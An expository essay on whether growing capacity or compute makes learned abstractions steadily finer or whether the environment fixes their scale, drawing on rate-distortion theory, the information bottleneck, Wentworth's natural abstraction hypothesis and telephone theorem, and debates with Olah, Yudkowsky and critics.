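# Does more computing power make the best abstractions finer, or does the world fix their scale?

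## Two predictions about what more computing power does to abstractions

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. For example, a steel gear in a gearbox contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but an engineer who wants to predict what the gearbox will do next ignores almost all of that detail and records only the angle through which the gear has turned. From that angle and the tooth counts, she can work out the position of every other gear.

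Machines that learn from data also form summaries of this sort, and researchers disagree about what happens to the summaries as the machines grow. One view is that a bigger learner can store more, so its abstractions should keep getting finer. Another is that the world contains only a few summaries worth having, so extra power changes little once a learner has found them. The question matters to people who want to understand how AI systems work internally, because a system far more capable than any human will be much easier to understand if it still works with things like gears and angles.

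A summary can be made finer by tracking more quantities, such as the gear's temperature as well as its angle, or by tracking the same quantity more precisely. Both take more bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Recording the angle to the nearest degree means picking one of 360 values, which takes about 8.5 bits. Recording it to the nearest thousandth of a degree means picking one of 360,000 values, which takes about 18.5 bits. The same 18.5 bits could instead record the angle to the nearest degree and the temperature on a scale of 1,000 steps, since that also makes 360,000 combinations. So the claim that the bigger learner has finer abstractions is incomplete until we know how its extra bits are divided between more quantities and more precision.

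### Four resources that pass for one

"Computing power" is just as loose. It can mean capacity, which is the number of bits a summary may carry, or compute, which is the number of operations a learner or predictor can carry out. It can also mean the amount of training data or the precision of observation. A bigger notebook gives the engineer more capacity. A faster calculator gives her more compute, and with an enormous amount of it she could simulate the atoms instead of working with angles. Months of watching the gearbox give her data, from which she might learn that it slips when hot. A better protractor gives her precision, without which the extra digits she writes in a bigger notebook are noise. Developers who build a larger AI model usually increase capacity, compute and data together, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them was responsible for a result.

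The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a toy game that separates some of these issues. The board is a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. The score is the number of black squares in the top half plus the number of white squares in the bottom half. A program with no limit on its length can store two rules for each of the 36 squares, 72 in all. A program that has to be short does better with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which reduce the rules to four. The long program is finer because it treats each square separately, but both programs play perfectly and get the same score.

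If the scoring changed so that white squares counted on the outer rim and black squares counted in the inner four-by-four block, the halves would become useless. The essay's guess is that a short program would then learn "rim" and "middle", though no program was trained to test this. Goals also help to set the scale, and so do senses. A learner that sees only through a black-and-white camera will not come up with "blue", however large the learner is.

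### The two views

Engineers who compress sound and pictures have long used the rate-distortion function, which gives the fewest bits that will keep a summary's average error below a given level. Applied to learners, it suggests that a learner with little capacity drops whatever matters least to it, and with more capacity keeps some of what it used to drop. Once the engineer knows the gear's angle, she can still gain a little from knowing the temperature, then a little less from the wear on the teeth and the play in the bearing. The gains shrink, but nothing forces them to zero, so abstractions should keep getting finer as long as capacity grows. This view also leaves plenty of room for learners to disagree, because when a summary must leave something out, what it leaves out depends on someone's purposes.

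The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries which a wide range of learners, including people, converge on. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it and has done most of the research on it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme by Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, illustrates the argument with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse could never predict how the movement of each of the cat's hairs will affect it, because noise swamps such small effects before they reach it. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would matter to almost any nearby creature, whatever its goals. Wentworth's telephone theorem formalises this idea about distance. If little information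 travels from one part of the world to another, then learners with quite different designs should end up keeping the same few things, and a learner with ten times the capacity will find little more worth keeping.

### Olah's curve

The best-known picture of where this might lead comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an OpenAI team working on interpretability, the attempt to find out what a neural network has learned by examining its insides. Evan Hubinger described this picture that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

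The curve shows how interpretable models are as they become stronger. It starts high, with models such as linear regression, whose coefficients are easy to read, and then falls. Olah's explanation is that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they learn confused ones that don't quite match the real thing. Researchers have found single neurons in image networks that respond to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. This may be an example of the problem, with several concepts sharing a neuron because the network has too few neurons to represent them separately. As models improve further, the curve rises again because their concepts become crisper. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to fall again around human-level performance, as models moved on to concepts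 that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

Two image classifiers are weak evidence for the rise, and the second fall was a guess. The guess matters because Olah hoped that people might one day use an AI as a microscope. They would train a network only to predict, never to act, and then examine it to learn what it has found out about the world. This works only as long as people can understand what they find in the network.

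The two views make different predictions about the right-hand end of the curve. If abstractions get steadily finer as capacity grows, human concepts are just the ones that suit a learner with human-level capacity, and a larger learner will replace them as it replaced the confused ones. A strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis implies a plateau instead, because human concepts would already be close to the best available and anything more complicated would hardly improve prediction.

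Natural abstractions may exist, with human concepts only approximating them. Better models would then converge on the natural abstractions and move away from human concepts, much as physics moved from Newton to quantum mechanics. Interpretability would fall even though the hypothesis was true. People might still be able to learn the new concepts. A physicist from 200 years ago would find quantum mechanics bewildering, but with enough patience someone could teach it to him. So a decline in interpretability past human level would not by itself settle the argument. We would also need to know whether the new concepts were unfamiliar or simply too big for people to understand. Hubinger thought the second fall occurred only because an unaided human was interpreting the model. He found it plausible that an "amplified" overseer, a person with AI assistance, could keep interpretability rising or at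 least level.

### What Wentworth claims, and what he gives away

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis. It claims that when two learners share abstractions, this is almost entirely because they have similar senses, similar limits on memory and speed, and similar goals. If learners need not be similar in these ways, the paper argues, then for any abstraction we can describe a learner that lacks it.

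In his replies beneath the essay, Wentworth agrees that the learners need to share mostly the same environment, but says they need not share senses, goals or constraints. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He accepts that if capable systems under different pressures failed to converge, that would count squarely against the hypothesis, provided the systems had achieved fairly general-purpose capabilities. That condition is reasonable, but it means a defender can always say that a learner with odd concepts was not yet capable enough.

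Wentworth's central claim is that natural abstractions form a discrete set. *Natural Abstractions* again uses a gear to explain this. A learner might track the gear's rotational velocity and its temperature. It could in principle track only a weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights would give endlessly many slightly different summaries. Wentworth claims that capable learners instead use velocity, temperature, or both. A weak learner may use only some of the natural abstractions in its environment and a strong one nearly all, but both draw on the same set.

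His reason is that reasoning can be both efficient and correct only if it uses the natural abstractions. A learner can always do without an abstraction and reason at the lower level, which is "correct but costly". If it adopts an abstraction that does not fit the world, its predictions go wrong. Avoiding the natural abstractions takes exponentially large amounts of compute (he mentions simulating everything at the quantum level) or exponentially more training data.

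Wentworth uses an analogy with clustering to answer the objection that the best lossy summary of anything ought to shift a little whenever the budget or the goal does. Given points that form six clumps, several algorithms will disagree slightly about where each clump ends. Some may report six clusters and others two or three larger ones, but there is no smooth series of intermediate answers between two and six. Finer concepts are still possible, as when someone distinguishes seventeen kinds of snow, but refinement comes in steps. Lang, Chan and Jenner add that the set of abstractions is unlikely to be perfectly discrete, since slightly different abstractions may suit different learners. The claim is that the variation around each abstraction is small enough to keep them distinct.

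He expects AI systems to use concepts that people do not currently have but could use, with one large exception. On "really huge hardware", brute force could handle abstractions that do not fit in a human brain. He gives no figure for how huge. The exception is about capacity, whereas the argument about computational demands is about compute, and a system could run out of one long before the other. The exception may also weaken his prediction less than it seems to, because people can have a pointer to an abstraction without having the abstraction itself. For example, no one can hold in mind the full statistical distribution of DNA sequences among trees, yet people can name it, ask what it would predict and think about how to estimate it.

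### Adding concepts or replacing them

If more compute does turn up new low-level concepts, small details that are nearly useless individually might still add up when a model combines a great many of them in one long calculation. Defenders of the hypothesis admit they are assuming that the details would never be useful enough to justify the compute needed to track them, at least for most purposes. They would like to prove this but have not done so.

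Their fallback argument is that new low-level concepts would join the high-level ones rather than replace them, because the high-level ones are already about as efficient as possible for the tasks they serve. Physicists know about relativity and have fast computers, but they still use Newton's laws where those are accurate enough. Similarly, an AI might use a lower-level model to fine-tune a single action, such as aiming a weapon, but still reason about people and social groups when deciding what to do, because modelling the atoms would take vastly more computation and barely improve the decision.

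Rate-distortion reasoning doesn't guarantee that old concepts survive when a summary becomes finer, as the gear's angle shows. Suppose a learner divides the full circle into three equal sectors and remembers only which one the gear is in. If it is then allowed four sectors, all angles are equally likely, and it wants to keep its typical error small, it should redraw the boundaries every 90 degrees. The sector from 90 to 180 then straddles the old boundary at 120, so someone who knows the new sector cannot always recover the old one, and the old concept is lost. Six sectors would have preserved it by splitting each old sector in two. Whether the old concepts survive therefore depends on the problem, and it matters a great deal to a person who learned to interpret the three-sector machine.

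### The expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects human concepts to be a poor guide from the start. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, he writes that an AI does not build its thoughts out of the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He thinks its numbers are opaque, and that even someone who could see past them would very likely find little that translates into human thinking.

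Wentworth regards this as the main difference between himself and Yudkowsky, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) he gives Yudkowsky's side a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right. In that case, he says, interpretability would at best yield weak rules of thumb that generalise badly. He illustrates the extreme with an AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. It could pass a physics exam by simulating the examiner, without using the concepts in the questions. Wentworth does not expect anyone to build such an AI. Both sides can agree that a learner with unlimited compute needs no abstractions, so their disagreement is about learners with limited compute.

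Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is much milder than the essay. He expects noticeable overlap in purely predictive concepts about the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts to do with action, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI with nothing corresponding to effort might have no category for "easy to understand". This account is hard to reconcile with "utterly alien", and it is more useful because it identifies where to look for differences. The natural abstraction argument is weakest for reflective concepts, because it relies on the environment to fix concepts, and the environment does not fix a concept whose boundary lies inside the learner. None of this depends on fineness, since two learners could have equally fine concepts and still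 divide up the world in different places.

The table sets out what the rate-distortion view and the natural abstraction view would each lead one to expect as learners grow.

| | Rate-distortion view | Natural abstraction view |
|---|---|---|
| Fineness | Steady refinement, with shrinking gains | Plateaus, with occasional steps when a new abstraction comes within reach |
| Older concepts | May disappear when the learner redraws its boundaries | Stay in use, with new ones added beside them |
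| Closeness to human concepts | Drift away once capacity passes the human level | Remain learnable by people, until the hardware is huge enough for abstractions that no brain can hold |

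## A decision-maker with a limited number of bits

The case for ever finer abstractions rests on the rate-distortion function. Let X be the system, Z a summary of it, and d(X, Z) the error from using Z in place of X. The number of bits that Z carries about X is their mutual information, I(X; Z). The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest I(X; Z) possible with an average error of at most D. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, also give the inverse, D(R), the least average error that a summary of R bits can achieve.

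Reducing the error never reduces the number of bits the summary needs, and each further cut in error takes at least as many extra bits as the last cut of the same size. The gains from capacity therefore shrink, but the general theorem doesn't determine how quickly this happens or what the extra bits are used for.

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, applied the idea to choosing actions. Their decision-maker observes which of several tasks it faces, y, and picks an action, x, which has utility U(x, y). Lost utility takes the place of error. The relevant bits are now I(x; y), which measures how strongly the choice of action depends on the task. The decision-maker maximises

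average utility − (1/β) × I(x; y),

so 1/β is the price of information in units of utility. When β is very large, information is nearly free and the decision-maker can fit its action to each task. When β is close to zero, it cannot afford to tell the tasks apart and behaves the same way in all of them. Abstraction in this model means treating different situations alike.

Under the best policy, the decision-maker has a default mix of actions, p(x). In task y it multiplies the default probability of each action by e^(βU(x, y)) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The default has to equal the average of its action probabilities across all the tasks, so Genewein and Braun start from a guess and alternate between updating the policy and updating the default until the probabilities stop changing.

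### Two specialists and a compromise

In the first experiment, each action is a pair of numbers. The reward is the first number in task 1 and the difference between the two numbers in task 2. The tasks are equally likely, and the decision-maker has four actions to choose from.

| Action | Utility in task 1 | Utility in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| [0.7, 0] | 0.7 | 0.7 |
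| [1, 1] | 1 | 0 |

Two of the actions are specialists, each earning 1 in one task and 0 in the other. The action [0.7, 0] is a compromise. Always choosing the right specialist earns 1 and takes one bit per decision to identify the task. A decision-maker with no bits does best with the compromise, which earns 0.7, because picking a specialist without knowing the task earns only 0.5 on average.

At β = 100 the simulated decision-maker always chose the right specialist, and at β = 1 it always chose the compromise. Between these values, as the penalty on information (1/β) rose, it at first kept choosing specialists but picked the wrong one increasingly often. Then, near 1/β = 0.55, it switched abruptly to the compromise.

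The utilities determine the switching point. If the decision-maker uses only the specialists, its best score after subtracting the information penalty is (1/β) × ln[(e^β + 1)/2]. The compromise needs no information and scores 0.7. The two scores are equal when 1/β is about 0.555. Just below that value, the decision-maker picks the right specialist about 86% of the time and uses about 0.41 bits per decision, while just above it, the decision-maker switches to the compromise and uses no bits.

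In this decision problem, the concept is lost suddenly as β varies but gradually as capacity varies. At the critical value of β, every mixture of the two policies scores equally well, and in the simulation all three useful actions were equally probable at the switch. A decision-maker with a fixed limit of 0.2 bits would choose the compromise about half the time, and a slightly higher limit would shift that balance slightly.

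### Tasks that stay merged

The second experiment uses a three-by-three grid of squares, and an action is any pattern of black and white, so there are 512 actions. In Task 1, a pattern scores one point per black square, but only if one row and one column are entirely white. The highest possible score is therefore 4, which nine patterns achieve. In Task 2, any pattern with exactly four black squares scores 4 points, and there are 126 such patterns. In Task 3, a pattern scores one point per black square if the number of black squares is even, so the best patterns have eight.

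At β = 10, when the penalty for using information was light, the decision-maker used an eight-square pattern in task 3. It used the same nine patterns in tasks 1 and 2, and none of the 117 others that would have done just as well in task 2, because responding differently to the two tasks would have used more bits without earning more points. At β = 0.1, with a heavier penalty, it responded to task 3 in the same way as to the other two, since a four-square pattern earns 4 points there too.

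If the three tasks are equally likely, it takes 1.58 bits to say which one has come up, but perfect play needs only 0.92 bits. A decision-maker with a hundred bits would still treat tasks 1 and 2 as the same. So abstractions can stop getting finer even in the model where more bits seem to make them finer.

The payoffs keep the decision-maker from separating tasks 1 and 2. If task 2 rewarded five black squares instead of four, no pattern would be optimal for both tasks, and the decision-maker would distinguish them once it had enough bits. This is not enough to establish the natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that learners with quite different goals stop refining their abstractions at the same point.

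Genewein and Braun argue that abstractions arise because processing is limited. They present this as a reversal of the usual view, in which grouping things together is a demanding extra step. They call the limit computational, though they restrict mutual information, which is capacity. They also point out that small samples and noisy observations cap the mutual information however much computing power is available.

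Their framework leaves out the computation needed to find the default mix. A straightforward version of their calculation looks up the utility of every action in every task on each round. That is easy with 512 patterns, but a six-by-six grid has about 69 billion. At that size, the decision-maker could run out of compute long before it reached its capacity limit.

### How much there is to refine

The payoffs in these experiments are tiny tables. For a richer environment, suppose that the system has many independent components, each a random number with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The variance of a component is its average squared distance from its mean. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) gives the standard formula for the number of bits needed to describe one component. A component with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits to describe with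 average squared error D. Each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error.

Now suppose one summary has to cover all the components with the lowest possible total squared error. A little extra capacity reduces a component's error in proportion to the error it still has. If one component has an error of 4 and another an error of 1, moving a little capacity from the second to the first lowers the total. Such moves can no longer lower the total once every component that receives bits has the same error, θ. A component whose variance is below θ receives no bits, because guessing its average already keeps its error below θ.

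So a component with variance σ² has an error of σ² or θ, whichever is smaller. It gets ½ log₂(σ²/θ) bits if σ² exceeds θ, and none otherwise. Engineers call this reverse water-filling, and θ is the water level. Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources*, explain that with a very small budget only the component with the largest variance gets any bits, and with a very large one they all do. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) applies the rule to data from several Gaussian clusters and finds that, once the cluster is known, the same water level applies to every cluster.

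How many components a learner tracks therefore depends on the list of their variances, called the spectrum. Two invented worlds with 100 components each illustrate this. In the gapped world, two components have variance 100 and the other 98 have variance 0.01. In the sloping world, component k has variance 100/k², so the variances run from 100 down to 0.01 without a break.

| | Gapped world | Sloping world |
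|---|---|---|
| Components tracked at water level 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Components tracked at water level 0.02 | 2 | 70 |
| Bits needed at water level 1 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| Bits needed at water level 0.02 | 12.3 | 97.6 |
| Total squared error at water level 1 | 2.98 | 18.5 |
| Total squared error at water level 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.8 |

In the gapped world, lowering the level takes 5.6 extra bits, all of which go into precision. The typical error on each of the two large components falls from 1 to about 0.14, and the learner still tracks nothing else. In the sloping world, the same change takes 86 extra bits. About 25 of them sharpen the nine components that the learner already tracked, and the other 61 are used to track 61 new ones.

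The plateau in the gapped world ends when the learner has 13.3 bits. The water level then reaches 0.01, and all 98 faint components become worth tracking at once. Those first 13.3 bits reduce the total squared error from 201 to 1, and the next 100 bits reduce it only to 0.25. The same theory describes both worlds, but someone who watched learners grow in the gapped world would conclude that the world fixes the scale of abstractions, while someone who watched them in the sloping world would conclude that capacity does.

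The spectrum depends on the learner's priorities as well as the environment, because each variance is weighted by how much errors in that component matter. If a faint component signalled that a machine was about to explode, a learner might weight its squared error 10,000 times more heavily. The component's effective variance would then rise from 0.01 to 100, and it would join the two large ones. A wide gap still makes the result robust, since only an extreme change in priorities would close it.

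A gap also doesn't fully determine which quantities the learner uses. The two large components have equal variance, so any two perpendicular axes in their plane work equally well. Two learners could keep the same information but describe it with different mixtures, like the weighted sums of a gear's velocity and temperature that Wentworth expects capable learners to avoid. Reverse water-filling gives no reason to avoid such mixtures when the variances are equal.

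The cut-off at the water level also depends on the kind of error. Qian and colleagues add a requirement that the reconstructions have nearly the same statistical distribution as the originals, so that, for example, a compressed photograph has realistic texture instead of blur. While both this requirement and the limit on error are active, even the faintest component gets some bits. The decoder has to add some variation back into the faint components anyway, and a little information about the true values makes that variation more accurate.

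Sampling a signal more often cannot make up for having too few bits to describe it. A signal with a limited range of frequencies can be recovered exactly from samples taken above a certain rate, called the Nyquist rate, if each sample is perfectly precise. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018), in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, show that when the number of bits is limited, sampling below this rate is usually enough to reach the lowest possible error. The faint frequencies would get no bits anyway, so measuring them would not reduce the error. Sampling at the full Nyquist rate becomes necessary in general only as the number of bits grows without limit.

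### Where useful information runs out

Squared error makes every component worth describing eventually. Often, though, a learner wants to predict one particular thing. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, is a form of lossy compression for that purpose. It takes data X and a relevance variable Y, the thing to predict, and looks for a summary T that minimises

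I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y).

The method penalises every bit the summary keeps about the data and rewards only bits that help to predict Y. As before, a larger β favours keeping more. Physicists have also applied the method to magnets.

The credit is limited because I(T; Y) can never exceed I(X; Y). The learner computes T from X alone, so T adds nothing about Y for someone who already has X. The information that X holds about Y is therefore the sum of what T holds about Y and what X would add for someone who knew T. The second part cannot be negative, so the first cannot exceed the total. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) state the general form of this result, the data-processing inequality, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*.

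A summary that reaches the ceiling is a sufficient statistic. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 100 times and wants to predict the next flip. The full record takes up to 100 bits, but the number of heads takes at most 6.7 bits and predicts just as well. The order of the flips carries no information about the bias, so a learner gains nothing from having the capacity to store the whole record.

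Arumugam and colleagues show that the information a decision-maker must carry from its beliefs to its action never exceeds the entropy of the best action, which is the number of bits needed to name it. With 16 possible actions, four bits are always enough, however complicated the world is. Working out what those four bits should be may still take an enormous amount of compute.

Once the target is fixed, these ceilings guarantee a plateau, but reaching it may take a very large number of bits, because the smallest sufficient statistic need not be small. In the sloping world, a learner whose target is the exact state of all 100 components has no sufficient statistic shorter than the state itself. Changing the target can also raise the ceiling. If the coin's owner wants to know whether its bias drifted during the experiment, the order of the flips matters again.

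### The cost of smaller cells

The bit counts so far often understate the resources that refinement requires. Many learners and engineering tools divide a system's possible states into cells and store something separately for each cell. Halving the width of the cells doubles their number along a line, multiplies it by four in a square and by eight in a cube, and by 2ⁿ in n dimensions. With 100 dimensions, one halving multiplies the number of cells by about 10³⁰, although naming a cell takes only 100 more bits.

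Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, prove that clever cell shapes cannot avoid this growth in general. They study finite abstractions, which engineers use to check, for instance, that a vehicle never enters an unsafe region. A finite abstraction replaces a continuous system with a finite set of cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever the system could move between them. The arrows cover every real trajectory but also allow many paths that no real trajectory follows. The error is the squared distance from the real trajectory to the farthest path that starts in the same cell, averaged over time steps and starting points.

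For an average error of at most D, their bound has the form

log(number of cells) ≥ C − (n/2) × log D,

where C depends on the system and on the number of time steps. Halving the typical distance cuts D to a quarter, so the bound on the number of cells rises by a factor of 2 to the power n, exactly as for a plain grid. The proof treats the abstraction as a lossy code for trajectories and applies rate-distortion theory to it.

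They checked the bound exactly on the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. The best possible error is twice the bound. For long trajectories, looking one step further ahead requires nearly twice as many cells for the same error, because the map doubles small differences at each step.

In a three-dimensional example, ordinary uniform grids had about 100 times the minimum error that the bound allows. If some abstraction could reach the bound, it would match the error of those grids with about a thousandth of the cells. No one has built such an abstraction for that system, so the gap may partly reflect a loose bound. Still, the gap suggests that redrawing the cells may reduce error more than adding cells.

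Some systems escape the explosion because their own behaviour soon makes fine differences between starting points irrelevant. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer describe one that always settles towards a single resting state. They divide its states into nested shells around that state, plus a small core. Over a long enough run, the system spends almost all its time in the core, and adding shells makes the average error as small as one likes. The number of shells needed does not grow with the number of dimensions the way the number of cells in a grid does.

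### Refining only when it pays

A learner might begin with a coarse abstraction and refine it as needed. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) proposes a rule for when to refine it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The rule compares two parts of the error in the program's estimates of future reward. Learning error comes from not yet having solved the simplified problem, while abstraction error comes from the simplification itself, which groups situations that differ in their consequences. While learning error is larger, more practice at the current resolution helps. Once it has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, the program should refine the abstraction.

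Rosas builds a family of abstractions indexed by β. Raising β lets the abstraction keep more information about states, actions, or both. He tested the rule on three small standard problems and measured how much of the full description remained when the program first reached optimal performance. In Four Rooms, a navigation task, the abstraction kept the equivalent of 32% of the 1,664 combinations of state and action. It kept 16% in Taxi, where a driver collects and delivers passengers, and 13% in DoorKey, where the program must fetch a key before it can open a door.

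A method that merges combinations only when they are exactly equivalent kept 95%, 33% and 20%. The adaptive abstractions could be coarser because they ignored differences in value that did not change the best action. Most of the compression was among states in Four Rooms and among actions in Taxi, since picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations. The program settled at an intermediate resolution in Four Rooms and DoorKey, but in Taxi performance improved only at fairly high resolution. The tasks set the stopping points, as they did on Genewein and Braun's grid.

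Rosas notes that successive abstractions need not be nested, so a finer abstraction can lose concepts that a coarser one had, as happened in the gear example when three sectors became four. He also mentions making β very large and directly limiting the number of abstract states and actions to get hard-edged abstractions for interpretation.

He also looked at what the abstractions contained, using a simulated ring of computers that fail more often when their neighbours are down. A ring of N machines has 2 to the power N states, and as N grew, near-optimal control needed a shrinking fraction of the full information. The abstract states carried an average of about 1.2 bits of information on which failure patterns occurred among groups of three neighbouring machines, and nearly one bit on the total number of failures. A human operator would probably watch much the same features. But these features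 overlap, and none matched the abstraction closely. The largest ring in this analysis had seven machines, and so only 128 states.

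## A box of gas and the information that survives at a distance

A learner in the last section's gapped world plateaus because its environment has a few large components and many faint ones. In arguing for a fixed scale, Wentworth tries to explain why the real world should often look like that. He argues that information deteriorates as it travels, and that only a small part of it survives at a distance.

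In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and mishearings usually garble it before it reaches the end. Wentworth models the physical world as many such lines. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through many layers of air, each of which adds some noise.

### The telephone theorem

M₀ is the state of the toaster, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are the states of the successive layers. Each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. The layers can also be snapshots of one system at successive moments, with distance measured in time instead of space.

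The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) measures how much information layer n carries about the origin, M₀. It never increases along the chain, by the data-processing inequality, and since it can't be negative, it must approach a limit. Far enough along the chain, further layers therefore lose almost no information about M₀.

The rest of the proof works out what form the surviving information takes. The loss between layer n and a later layer equals the information about the origin that someone who already knew the later layer would still gain from layer n. Once the losses have shrunk to zero, that person would gain nothing more from layer n. Someone who already knew layer n would also gain nothing from the later layer, because everything it contains about the origin came through layer n. So a person would reach the same beliefs about the origin from either layer alone.

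Write fₙ(Mₙ) for those beliefs, meaning the probability of each possible origin given the state of layer n. Then

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁),

with an accuracy that becomes perfect as n grows. Wentworth calls an equation of this kind a deterministic constraint. His telephone theorem is the result that only such constraints carry information over unlimited distances.

Suppose the whispered message is a colour, red or blue, and a size, large or small, with all four combinations equally likely. Every player repeats the colour correctly but swaps the size 1% of the time. The first listener has 0.92 bits of information about the original size, the tenth has 0.56 and the hundredth has 0.013. They all have the full bit of information about the colour.

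The constraint needs to hold only in the limit, so a quantity can survive even though no single step preserves it exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, and then repeats the process with each new piece. Suppose every cut is off by about a millimetre, independently of the others. After 20 rounds there are about a million pieces, and a typical one differs from the original by 4.5 millimetres because the errors of all its ancestors add up. But the average length is off by only about one millimetre, and it stays that close however many rounds follow.

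This happens because in round k the average shifts by the mean of 2ᵏ independent errors. If the error in a single cut has variance σ², that mean has variance σ²/2ᵏ, and the total variance over all rounds, σ²(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), never exceeds σ². By round 20 the average shifts by only about a thousandth of a millimetre. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that holds only in the limit works by averaging away independent errors, but he hasn't proved it.

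### What survives in a gas

In a sealed, insulated box of gas, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Molecules behave roughly like billiard balls. If one ball strikes another slightly off-centre, the second ball leaves at a slightly wrong angle and hits the next one even further off-centre. After enough collisions, an observer who began with a very good but imperfect record of the molecules can no longer tell where any of them is.

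Collisions never change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so an early estimate of these stays as accurate as it was. A litre of air contains nearly 3 × 10²² molecules, but Wentworth concludes that these three quantities contain all the information about the present gas that helps predict its distant future. Pressure, temperature and volume contain the same information, so they would work equally well.

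If the molecules obeyed exact, reversible laws, the rest of the information would survive in relations between the leading digits of their positions and velocities and much later digits. Wentworth compares this to someone who flips two coins in secret and announces only that they match. The listener gains a full bit about the pair but learns nothing about either coin. Similarly, an observer whose instruments read only the leading digits cannot recover the information held in those relations.

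### How large the summary is

Lang, Chan and Jenner wrote out a formal proof of the theorem, but they think it supports much less than readers tend to conclude. The theorem places no limit on the size of the surviving summary. A chain that loses nothing satisfies it, and the summary is then the whole original. Digital copying comes close to this, since a computer file can pass through thousands of copies intact. Cells also copy billions of letters of DNA with very few errors.

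The theorem doesn't make the summary easy to understand either. The function fₙ is a complete probability distribution over possible origins, and it may be more complicated than its one-letter notation suggests.

Wentworth has accepted much of this. He had assumed from his experience with physics that deterministic constraints would be few, and he now grants that this is arguably false in general. In slides on the hypothesis, he presents the small size of the summaries as an empirical finding, and adds that something like it must hold fairly often for science to work as it does. He has also pointed out that summaries could be too large to be useful. In a system with 6 × 10²³ variables, a summary with only ten million fewer variables would be no help.

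The three critics also argue that the result may depend on how we describe the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions then share information, since each reveals which side the other is on. Physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in the critics' example these two numbers share no information. Wentworth answers that physics is local, so the world is already divided into neighbouring patches of space, and a description that mixes distant patches is artificial. The critics are not convinced, because the centre of mass is an ordinary quantity to track.

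### Finite distances

An infinitely long chain is also the wrong setting for most concepts. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would wipe out information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. If only information that lasts for ever counted as natural, a gear's speed would not count. Wentworth agrees that the finite case is the one that matters, and has said that it proved harder than he expected.

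A weaker result does hold for finite chains. Suppose the origin contains 100 bits and the chain has a million layers, divided into 1,000 equal stretches. The chain can lose at most 100 bits in total, so fewer than 100 stretches can lose more than one bit each. The other 900 or more are nearly flat. Lang, Chan and Jenner describe an unpublished result of Wentworth's that uses a similar limit, and the hope is that interesting abstractions lie on the flat stretches. But the limit doesn't determine where those stretches are or how much information remains there. It also allows a slow decline, with every stretch losing a tenth of a bit. The critics therefore ask whether the world has separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition between them. This is the same choice as between the gapped and sloping worlds, with distance in place of bits.

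Some information about a gas is lost quickly, and some lasts. A molecule's direction of motion stops mattering after a few collisions, which in air takes about a billionth of a second. Its rough location matters for far longer. In perfectly still air, a molecule typically drifts only about 5 centimetres along any given direction in a minute, despite hundreds of billions of collisions. In a box a metre long, its position after an hour would still allow a slightly better than chance guess about which end it started from. The total energy stays the same for as long as the insulation holds. So the longer the forecast, the fewer quantities are worth tracking, and the list shrinks to Wentworth's three only after the slower variations have also evened out.

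### An observer who cares about one molecule

Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, questioned whether even these three quantities are natural for everyone. Perhaps pressure is useful only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it.

Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume summarise everything in the earlier state that helps predict the later one. The molecule's position is part of the later state, so this observer can use the same summary. Soto objected that the molecule's position can't be inferred from the pressure, because the gas could have the same pressure with the molecule in any corner.

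Wentworth answered that observers cannot freely choose what to track. Their instruments have limited precision, and chaos makes anything finer than the usual variables useless for predicting a much later state. They can only choose to track less than those variables. For instance, someone who wanted to know the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position could do no better than guess, and so would need no abstraction.

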